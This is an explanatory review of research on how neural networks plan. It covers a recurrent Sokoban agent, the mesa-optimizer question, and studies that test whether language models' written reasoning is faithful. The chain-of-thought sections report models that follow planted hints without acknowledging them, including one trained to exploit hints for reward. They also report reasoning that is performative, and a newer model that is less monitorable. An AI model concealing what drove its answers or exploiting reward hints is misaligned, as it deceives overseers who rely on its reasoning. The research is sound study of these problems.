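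The factor matters so much because its effect compounds with each square. If each extension passed on 80% of the activation (an invented figure), only $0.8^{15} \approx 4\%$ would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the share passed on to 96% per square, leaving 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so the activation would grow with distance, and the negative values that should cancel a bad route would have to offset a growing activation. The real network behaved similarly and became chaotic at the higher setting.

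The fix supports the diagnosis that long plans fade. It is weaker evidence about the extension kernels, because the team scaled all the hidden-state kernels, including those of channels that don't hold the plan. Scaling only the path channels' kernels didn't work as well.

### Other networks, and what remains unexplained

The team looked for the same structure in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method labelled channels as path channels if they predicted future moves well enough. It found 28 to 36 movement channels in each network, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had extension kernels that reach forward and backward, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. On the original network, the method agreed only moderately with labels assigned by hand (F1 of 73.7%). The team compared weights and channels in the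 additional networks, so there is only indirect evidence that these parts function the same way there.

In copies of the original network saved during training, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. By then, an index comparing the average weight from each direction to itself with the average weight between different directions had risen from −1 to its maximum of +1. However, the index reaches +1 as soon as the first average is positive and the second negative, even if both are tiny. The weights kept growing long afterwards, so the mechanism may have become effective only later.

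Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and returns to the first, and the team doesn't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets that are fairly close, rather than in every direction. The extension kernels show the expected pattern on average, but most of the individual kernels the team plotted don't.

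### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues had compared their agent's planning to parallel bidirectional search, based on qualitative evidence from watching decoded plans develop on selected levels. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the agent abandoned a direct route that turned out to be blocked. The kernels provide a mechanism for most of this behavior. They extend routes forward and backward on every square at once, and negative values remove blocked routes.

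In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had doubted that the DRC searches. Their stricter definition of search requires a choice between competing plans, and they had found no sign that the DRC represents several plans at the same time and no mechanism for comparing them. They had also failed to decode a value for each plan.

The later analysis found that, in the level with two routes, the path channels hold both plans at once and the winner-takes-all kernels select one. Cruz's experiments suggested that Leela also represents two lines of play, but did not show how it compares them, so the evidence for selection is better in the DRC.

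It is harder to settle whether the network evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the path activations works like a value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the kernels pass the result along the route to the square where the network makes the choice. This may explain why their earlier attempt to decode a value failed. They had looked for the value of a whole plan, but the path channels spread that value over many squares, in the same activations that represent the moves.

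The strength of a route depends not only on how good it is, but also on how straight it is, how soon it reaches the target, and a built-in advantage for some directions. In the two-route level, "down" won only because of that advantage. In their talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe what they found as "sort of a value function". The published abstract calls the algorithm "planning-like", while the first version of the paper had "learned search" in its title.

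The network also handles each box separately. The team found no single representation of the whole board as it would look after a series of pushes, which is what A* evaluates. This matters in Sokoban because a good route for one box may block another. The agent often avoids such conflicts, so something in the network must account for them, perhaps the channels the team couldn't label. The DRC therefore seems to search over routes for a single box, but there is much less evidence that it searches over solutions to a whole level.

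### The claim of a mesa-optimizer

The answer affects a larger claim by Taufeeque and colleagues, who say their work establishes that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". The term *mesa-optimizer* comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what happens if training produces a network that itself optimizes for something. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process the *base optimizer*. The network's goal, its *mesa-objective*, may differ from the one used in training. If every door in training is red, for example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to go to red things and fail in a building with blue doors.

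"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Producing good results is not enough to meet this definition. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. Because the definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, an analysis of the system's weights is the right kind of evidence.

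The DRC meets the first part of the definition to the extent that its choice between routes counts as search. It is more doubtful that the network explicitly represents an objective, as the definition also requires. It has entity channels that mark the targets and kernels that favour routes leading to them, but the team didn't identify any component that scores a finished plan. The goal of getting boxes onto targets is distributed among the encoder's filters, which start routes at targets, and the kernels that extend or cancel those routes. This isn't an explicit objective on a strict reading, but it may be on a looser one, since researchers can point to the weights and activations that favour one outcome over another.

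Taufeeque and colleagues support their claim by pointing to a difference between the learned value and the reward. The reward penalises every step, but the path activations don't depend on route length. They consider the mismatch harmless because shorter routes usually connect first. The experiment with routes of 13 and 7 pushes shows that the learned value and the reward can diverge, but only after researchers had placed half-finished routes in the network's state. The network separately estimates future reward, and this estimate probably does depend on length. The team suspects that the network computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels.

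Taufeeque and colleagues had called the network a mesa-optimizer in their 2024 summary for general readers, before they understood its algorithm. They added that it wasn't clear the network would behave as a utility maximizer. In their paper of the same year, they doubted that it searched at all, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires search.

A network simpler than the DRC can still count as a learned optimizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short report on earlier work at the same organisation, FAR AI, describes a network that marks dead ends as negative and spreads the marking back to the last junction, until only the path between two points remains. The report calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but not a very useful one to study because it can pursue so few goals. The DRC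 has a richer plan and acts on it over many steps, but it prunes in a similar way, and its goals are also limited to what its filters detect.

A better test would be to change the objective. The edits to path channels changed routes and next actions, but not where the boxes should end up. If researchers could make the network represent an ordinary square as a target, and the agent then planned routes to it and pushed boxes there, they would have shown that they can locate and edit the agent's goal.

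Even a clear answer would not fully settle the safety question. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system a coherent objective, but noted that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The DRC is still a useful test case because researchers partly understand its mechanism and can check proposed methods for finding goals against it.

### What made the analysis possible

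The DRC has about 1.3 million parameters, around a hundredth of the 124 million in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its small number of channels probably mattered more for working out the algorithm than its small number of weights, since people can inspect 96 channels one by one. By comparison, the transcoder used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

The network's design also made the algorithm easier to work out. The network applies the same kernels on every square and every tick, so an explanation of how one kernel extends a route to the right holds everywhere on the board. The channels follow the layout of the board, so the team could compare a channel directly with the path a box later took. Sokoban's small number of possible actions helped too.

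Each attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude explains much less, because it covers only one output on one prompt. The graph for the carrot couplet, for example, doesn't show whether Claude plans other couplets the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast such local explanations with their own, which refers to weights that stay the same on every level. They concede that the graphs for Claude, taken together, might describe a larger mechanism than theirs.

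The contrast is partly a matter of degree. The kernels are the same on every level, but their effect depends on gates whose values change with the board, and the team needed examples of play to work out what the channels meant. Their account doesn't predict every choice the agent makes, but it led to predictions they could test on hundreds of levels. One was that a route will survive if its negative neighbour becomes positive.

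Analysing weights in this way is harder in a transformer because the positions that exchange information through attention vary with the text, whereas a kernel in the DRC always connects the same neighbouring squares. An attribution graph avoids this difficulty by treating the attention pattern on one prompt as fixed, so its explanation applies only to that prompt. Attention doesn't rule out such an analysis, since researchers have worked out the algorithm of a small transformer that finds paths in trees. For a large language model, they would also have to find units as easy to interpret as the path channels, and they would have no board to check them against.

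## Reading plans written out as step-by-step reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning can use the result of one forward pass as the starting point for the next. For example, to tell whether the digit 7 occurs an even or an odd number of times in a long string, it can copy out the digits and, after each one, write whether the count so far is "even" or "odd". Each label depends only on the previous label and the digit just copied, so every step is easy, however long the string is. A model that has to answer immediately must process the whole string within its fixed number of layers.

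The chain of thought therefore gives the model a loop, as the hidden state does for the DRC. The model can also write out its plan, for example "I'll convert this number to decimal first", which anyone can read without training a probe. Researchers still have to test whether the model acts on that plan. A language model has also learned from its training text what reasoning sounds like, a problem that didn't arise with Sokoban.

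### What the two loops carry

Between game steps, the DRC carries over its whole recurrent state. On a 10×10 board, each of its three layers holds two numbers for every channel on every square, because an LSTM stores a cell state as well as an output:

$$3 \times 100 \times 32 \times 2 = 19{,}200$$

One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, and usually much less, because most tokens are easy to predict from the text before them. Even if the DRC stored only one bit in each number, it would carry more than a thousand times as much information as one token.

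This comparison understates how much information the written loop can carry. Later tokens can also attend to the activations stored at earlier ones, which hold far more than 17 bits, although this doesn't increase the serial depth. The model can spread a result over several tokens too. On an 8×8 board, the positions of the player and four boxes take at most 30 bits, so a short list of coordinates can record them.

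The text also grows, while the DRC has to reuse the same 19,200 numbers. A language model can look back at something it wrote a thousand tokens ago, whereas the DRC might have overwritten information that old. In ordinary text, though, each token commits the model to one choice, so it has to write out competing plans one after another. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, describes an alternative in which the model takes its final hidden vector directly as its next input. Such a vector could in principle represent several possible next steps at once. The DRC does something similar when its path channels hold two routes until one suppresses the other.

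### Cutting and editing the reasoning

When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the DRC's path channels from carrying information between steps, the agent solved less than half as many levels. The corresponding test for a language model is to remove or damage its written reasoning.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or replacing it with filler tokens. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the original text. Reliance varied widely between tasks. It was highest on AQuA and LogiQA, two benchmarks that require logical steps, perhaps because the models could not solve many of these problems without written reasoning. But across tasks, reliance was not strongly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy,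 so a higher score with reasoning doesn't show that the answer depends on what the text says.

If the answer doesn't change after an edit, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, much as the DRC often returned to a better plan after researchers imposed a worse one. A changed answer can also mislead, since an odd passage may confuse the model. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses more controlled tasks, such as matching brackets, in which researchers can corrupt a single step and look for the point where steps affect the answer most. Like most of the chess experiments, it includes only problems the model gets right, so it can't show how reasoning goes wrong.

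### Resampling a sentence

A plan may matter a great deal even if the model can't yet answer when it has just written it. Forcing an answer at that point would make the plan look useless. To avoid this, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish. For each sentence in its reasoning, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started again just before it. From the second set, they used only continuations in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. If $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ with the original sentence and $q(a)$ the probability with a different one, the sentence's importance is

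$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it, and its wrong answer is always the same. The importance is then $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 0.58$. It would be 0 if the sentence made no difference.

The team applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. When they used resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered most, including those where the model went back on an earlier step. A calculation often follows almost automatically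 from the plan before it, so if researchers remove the calculation, the model tends to write it again.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit, 6, has a leading zero in binary. Sentence 13 of its reasoning was a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which greatly raised its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. It later found that its two answers disagreed, checked its arithmetic and identified the leading zero. The importance of sentence 13 had not shown up in the forced answers.

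Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much a sentence changes the probability that a particular later sentence appears. As in the couplet experiments, researchers saw the later steps only after the model had written them. The test can therefore show that a written plan shapes the text after it, but not that the model had worked out the later steps in advance.

As a check, the team blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence at a time. The effects agreed only modestly with those of resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effects, while resampling also includes its indirect effects.

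Resampling can still underestimate a sentence's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model often writes the same idea again a few sentences after researchers remove it. The paper therefore measures what happens when the idea is absent from the whole text. The choice of problems also limits the results. On a problem that the model always solves, hardly any sentence could change the answer, even if the reasoning as a whole were essential.

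### Planting a hint

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer without revealing what decided it. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question once normally and once with a hint at a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and an honest account should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

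Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint led to 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

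| Hint towards a wrong answer | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

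The two methods give different results about which hints models leave unacknowledged. Claude's judgments suggest that models often don't acknowledge an expert's influence, while the other method finds that they almost always mention it. A model can mention a professor without acknowledging that it followed one, so the stricter standard seems more useful. But the gap shows how much a single percentage depends on the judge. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate of 74.8% is nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

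Some switches may not have been due to the hint, because almost any change to a prompt can alter an uncertain answer. This matters most for the weakest hints, such as the supposed earlier answer. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with that hint, so chance could account for a larger share of those switches and make the models look less honest than they were.

Young also found that models mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5% of cases, by a keyword search) than in their final answers (28.6%). He takes this as a sign that they suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that final answers are often short and give few reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

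*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint may lead the model to consider an argument that then changes its answer, and the text may include the argument without mentioning the hint. The paper therefore takes cases that failed the hint test and replaces their reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the text contributed to the original answer, even though it omitted the hint.

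Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

### Decoding the answer before the model writes it

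If a model has settled on an answer before it starts reasoning, it can't have worked the answer out in the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe on the model's activations, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far.

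The probes had to combine information from many tokens. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, which is another sign that plans have no fixed location in text.

On MMLU-Redux, a test mostly of general knowledge, the probe could predict the answer from the start, well before the reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The team measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved as the text went on, with 0 meaning that they improved equally fast. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the harder questions.

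Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* if the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has become confident internally. In one example, the probe was more than 90% confident before the reasoning began, yet DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times.

The probe may only have read a first guess that the model would have dropped if its reasoning had turned up an error. In another experiment that helps address this, the team stopped the reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens, so for most of these questions the rest of the reasoning contributed little to the result.

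The results are very different when each step depends on the one before. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed reasoning on 12 tasks, including the even-or-odd task from the start of this section. One of their models was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The probability that the probe gave the right answer stayed near 50% while the model counted, and rose above 90% only after the last digit. The model could have worked ahead of its text, since the full string was in the prompt, but there was no sign that it did. Without written reasoning, models did little better than chance on this task.

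A late rise like this doesn't necessarily show when a model decides, because its activations must also represent the word it is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the upcoming word from the final answer using puzzles with several named candidates. They probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. The probe predicted the upcoming name 96.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 23.4%. It predicted the final answer 22.1% of the time, close to the baseline of 18.6%.

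The confound doesn't explain every early result. On MMLU questions, Han and colleagues could decode Qwen3-8B's final answer much more easily than the next candidate it would mention. They changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell which made the difference. Still, the result fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that models often have an answer early for questions of this kind.

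Decisions about actions can form early too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the direction that encodes this decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. After a reversal, the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) takes a similar approach to yes-or-no questions, predicting the answer from the model's activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step". These experiments resemble the edits to the DRC's plan more closely than truncation does, because researchers change a decision inside the network and observe the effect. But they involve a single choice, not a sequence of steps.

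### Whether written backtracking is search

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me try another approach". If the model is rejecting one candidate plan and starting another, it is searching in text, but these phrases may also be a habit of style. The words alone are weak evidence of search because researchers can teach models to backtrack by training them on written records of searches, as *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) did for two games.

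Several findings suggest that much written reconsideration changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that what eight models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Thought Anchors* found that backtracking is important, but Bogdan and colleagues excluded everything after the point where the model had settled on an answer, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. The useful changes of direction may mostly come before the first complete answer.

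Boppana and colleagues compared backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations with the confidence of their probe. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, these appeared in 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. We would expect this difference if they reflect real uncertainty. However, they didn't reliably occur near the points where the probe's prediction changed, and the pattern differed between the two models. A difficult question could produce both low confidence and more hesitant wording, even if no particular "wait" marked a change of mind.

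Tasks with checkable steps provide a better test. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) has a model number its steps and write an explicit command to return to an earlier one. Researchers can compare these with the true state of the puzzle to see whether the model found the source of an error or only announced one. If step 1 is correct and steps 2 and 3 are wrong, returning to step 1 is a "perfect" backtrack. If step 2 is also correct, returning to step 1 still removes the mistake but discards a correct step. Returning from a position with no mistake doesn't count as a correction.

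A model that can undo its moves doesn't necessarily do so at the right time. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves in spatial puzzles. GPT-OSS then finished more puzzles but solved fewer correctly, and its accuracy fell by 5.8%. Weaker models backtracked heavily and completed more puzzles as a result, while stronger ones rarely backtracked.

Sokoban allows a more direct comparison with the DRC. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 120B on straight corridors with one player, one box and one target. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction, and the models had to write out every move. They did progressively worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. On long corridors they often repeated the same step until they ran out of tokens, and some solutions ended with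 the player standing on the target, which the rules make impossible.

These failures are little evidence about search, because a corridor offers no alternatives to compare. Monti and colleagues mainly blame counting errors, which accumulate. A model with a 2% chance of error at each step would get through 25 steps 60% of the time, but 100 steps only 13% of the time. Giving GPT-5-mini a conventional planning program helped only modestly, because the model often described the corridor to the program incorrectly. The loops are more informative about search, because a search procedure needs some record of what it has already tried, and the models did not use the record in their text.

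The three models date from 2025, and Monti and colleagues warn that how a puzzle is laid out as text affects the results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. Its eight test domains include Sokoban levels with up to 78 boxes. Good performance on such levels would be hard to explain without some form of planning, but it wouldn't show whether the backtracking in the text was responsible for it.

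Researchers could test whether a sentence rejecting a path causes the model to abandon it by adapting the experiment that blocked pruning in the DRC. They would remove the sentence, resample the text that follows while keeping the model from writing the rejection again, and check whether the model continues down the dead end. This requires neither a board nor recurrence inside the network, although the result is much easier to judge in a puzzle with known states.

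Models can backtrack without showing it in text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that reasons in hidden vectors switched from one stable answer to another in 32% of cases, and was more accurate when it did.

### When the text is needed

A model may need to write out some of its reasoning to solve a task and still leave other parts out. Xu and colleagues' counting results fit the argument from serial depth, and a model that left such steps out of its text might no longer be able to solve the task. But the argument applies only to steps the model can't do internally. On easier questions, the model may have its answer before it writes anything. Even on hard ones, the text can contain every step of a calculation and still omit the hint that made the model choose one approach over another.

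The written steps are therefore most informative about whether a model plans when the task is long and its steps depend on one another, so that cutting or changing a step spoils the result. They are less reliable for finding out why a model pursues a goal. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't match the model's computation exactly, because it may reveal dangerous behaviour often enough. How often it does so can vary between models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra, mainly because they feared that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

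## Separating the effect of recurrence from the effect of the board

The methods used to decode and redirect the DRC's plan have given weaker results on language models. The difference could come from the DRC's recurrence, its board-shaped memory, its small size or its training on a single game. Results from networks that share only some of these properties help narrow down the possibilities.

| | Grid of squares built in | No built-in grid |
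|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | DRC agents; recurrent maze networks | Looped transformers; models that reason in continuous vectors |
| Not recurrent | Sokoban ResNets; Leela | Ordinary language models; small transformers trained on trees, mazes or chess moves written as text |

A network counts as recurrent here only if it feeds its own activations back into the same layers, so reading the tokens it has written does not make a language model recurrent.

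### Sokoban agents with less recurrence

Bush and colleagues trained two more DRCs. DRC(1,9) has one layer that runs nine times per game step, and DRC(9,1) has nine different layers that run once each. Both do nine layer computations per step, the same number as DRC(3,3).

After 100 million training steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of ordinary levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved another 5.3% of medium levels, while DRC(1,9) gained only 0.8%, which may be chance. An agent can therefore benefit from extra time without running its layers several times per step, as long as it carries its state from one step to the next. The comparison is imperfect because nine different layers also have more weights than one.

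Probes and edits worked on both agents, but in DRC(9,1) the choice of layer mattered. Probes decoded the boxes' routes well only at layers 6 to 8. The probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, yet edits redirected boxes much more often at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan but only layer 6 changes it. Researchers who edit only the layer with the best probe score could therefore wrongly conclude that a plan has no effect.

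Taufeeque and colleagues studied the smallest agent, DRC(1,1), which does one layer computation per step. Its plan is less accurate at long range. It also paces, and thinking steps removed about 60% of its early cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). Their appendix on this agent describes probes but no edits, so there is less evidence that its plan controls its moves.

### Sokoban agents without recurrence

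Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as their DRC(3,3), but it learned more slowly. After 100 million training steps, the ResNet solved 18.6% of medium levels and the DRC solved 47.9%. After 2 billion steps, the ResNet solved 59.4% and the DRC solved 76.6%. Recurrence made the game easier to learn, but with more training the ResNet did better than the DRC had at 100 million steps.

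A probe that read all of the ResNet's layers together reached an F1 of 84.5%, while the best single-layer probe reached only 63.9%. The all-layer probe was still about 80% accurate on moves 50 steps away. Different layers probably hold different parts of the plan, so probing one layer at a time would underestimate how much of the plan the network represents.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that this ResNet causally represents its plan, but their appendix on it reports only probe results. Bush and colleagues provide better evidence because they edited the plan in their own 24-block ResNet. Edits at the first layer were very successful on both types of two-route level, although the team had to make the probe vectors four times as long. Later layers gave better probe scores but were harder to steer. The team suggests that the network forms a rough plan in its first layer and refines it afterwards.

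The probes support this. Their scores rose until about layer 10 for the boxes' routes and layer 16 for the agent's path, then fell, so the network may first work out where to push the boxes and then how the agent must walk. The team also saw decoded routes grow from boxes and targets across layers, much as they grow across ticks in the DRC. The team shows this for only four levels, and in two of them the network had no successful plan by layer 10.

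A deep network can do in successive layers what the DRC does in successive ticks. Each of the ResNet's 24 blocks contains two convolutional layers, so it has 48 layers per game step, compared with 9 in the DRC. However, the ResNet has to learn separate weights for each layer.

Leela has no recurrence and about 85 times as many parameters as the DRC, but researchers could still decode future moves from it and change its choices by patching. So neither the lack of recurrence nor a size of up to about 100 million parameters prevents these methods from working on a network with a board.

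### Failures in networks that have both

The same methods can also fail on networks that have both a board and recurrence. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. They first tested for the label that had worked in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent next enters a square, and found little evidence that the network represents it.

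Probing worked better when the label covered only the next 16 steps. A probe on a single square could then predict whether the agent would enter it, but the probe also needed the surrounding squares to predict the direction well. The decoded routes often led to a pill that makes the ghosts edible, or to an edible ghost. The agent may therefore plan only as far as its next target, whereas in Sokoban it seems to plan to the end of the level. These results are preliminary, but they show that a poorly chosen label can cause a probe to miss a plan even in a DRC. If a probe finds nothing in a language model, the cause may be the label rather than the lack of a board.

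Recurrent maze networks raise doubts about what extra iterations do. In a typical task, described in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), the network receives a picture of a maze and returns a map of the same size that marks the route, so researchers can see it without a probe. Researchers hoped that such networks would learn a procedure that gets closer to the solution with every iteration, so that a network trained on easy mazes could solve harder ones by running longer.

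Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this idea in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). An implicit network's output is the point at which further iterations would change nothing. Training on more varied mazes fixed some of the networks' failures but did not help them with harder mazes. Knutson and colleagues also found cases of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a network performs well in training but pursues a different goal on unfamiliar inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues cite the paper for the view that these networks do not learn a correct algorithm.

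Their own DRC had similar limits. On the levels made for human players, the modified agent solved 45% of those that fit within 10×10 squares, but 13% of those larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. Larger levels may be harder for other reasons too. Still, recurrence lets a network compute for longer but doesn't ensure that the computation works on a larger problem.

### Finding paths in trees

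*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with neither recurrence nor a board, trained to find paths in trees. It has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, almost the same number as the DRC, so size can't explain any difference in their results.

Each problem is a random binary tree with 16 nodes. The network receives a list of edges, a goal and the root, and it has to write the path from the root to the goal. It found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Working forward from the root is difficult because a node can have two children, only one of which leads to the goal. Each node has only one parent, so the network avoids this choice by working backward from the goal before it chooses its first step.

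Suppose the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 3→5, 3→6 and 5→8, the goal is 8, and the network has to choose the step after 1:

1. Layer 1 copies each edge's parent to the token position of its child. It also copies the goal, 8, to the last position in the text.
2. Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 8 and adds its parent, 5, to the last position.
3. Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 5 and adds 3.
4. Layer 4 finds the edge that ends in 3 and adds 1.

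The chain has now reached the current node, 1. The node just before it is 3, so the network writes 3.

The team tested this account by *causal scrubbing*. According to the account, the attention head in layer 3 supplies only the node two edges above the goal, so it should be possible to replace its output with its output from any other tree that has the same node in that place. They made this kind of swap in each layer, and the network performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching, which shows that an activation matters but not what it represents.

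The limit is five edges because the first of the six layers prepares the edges. For longer paths, the network also works backward from other nodes at the same time. It stores these pieces of path at token positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them in the last layers. A probe could decode the pieces with an F1 of 92.8%. Replacing the activations at these positions didn't affect performance on paths of up to four edges but reduced it on longer ones, especially those of more than five edges. The spare positions thus partly make up for the lack of serial depth, and filler tokens might help a language model in the same way.

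If the pieces don't connect, the network instead uses a rule of thumb, favouring child nodes that have children of their own. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines whether a single-layer transformer can get around the limit another way, by writing out the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it.

The tree network clearly looks ahead, because it works out later nodes and uses them to choose the next one. It has much less need to search, because the path up from the goal never branches. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only edge lists ordered from the leaves to the root.

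### Chess, mazes and blocks described in text

A transformer can also learn to represent a board that its designers didn't give it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the text of 16 million chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Linear probes on the larger model, which has 50 million parameters, identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights.

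Karvonen then deleted a piece from this internal board by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece on its square. With this edit, 92.0% of the model's moves were legal on the changed board, compared with 40.5% without it.

The chess model has no built-in board, so its probes had to be larger than the DRC's shared probe, which has 160 weights. The model stores the whole board in a single vector of 512 numbers, so each square needs its own probe. Each probe has 512 weights for each of the 13 possible contents of a square, or 6,656 weights in total.

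These probes decode the current position and the players' skill, not future moves. The puzzles that Jenner and colleagues collected for Leela could provide labels for future moves, but the model may be too weak to solve many of them. It won 64% of its games against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at about 1300 Elo.

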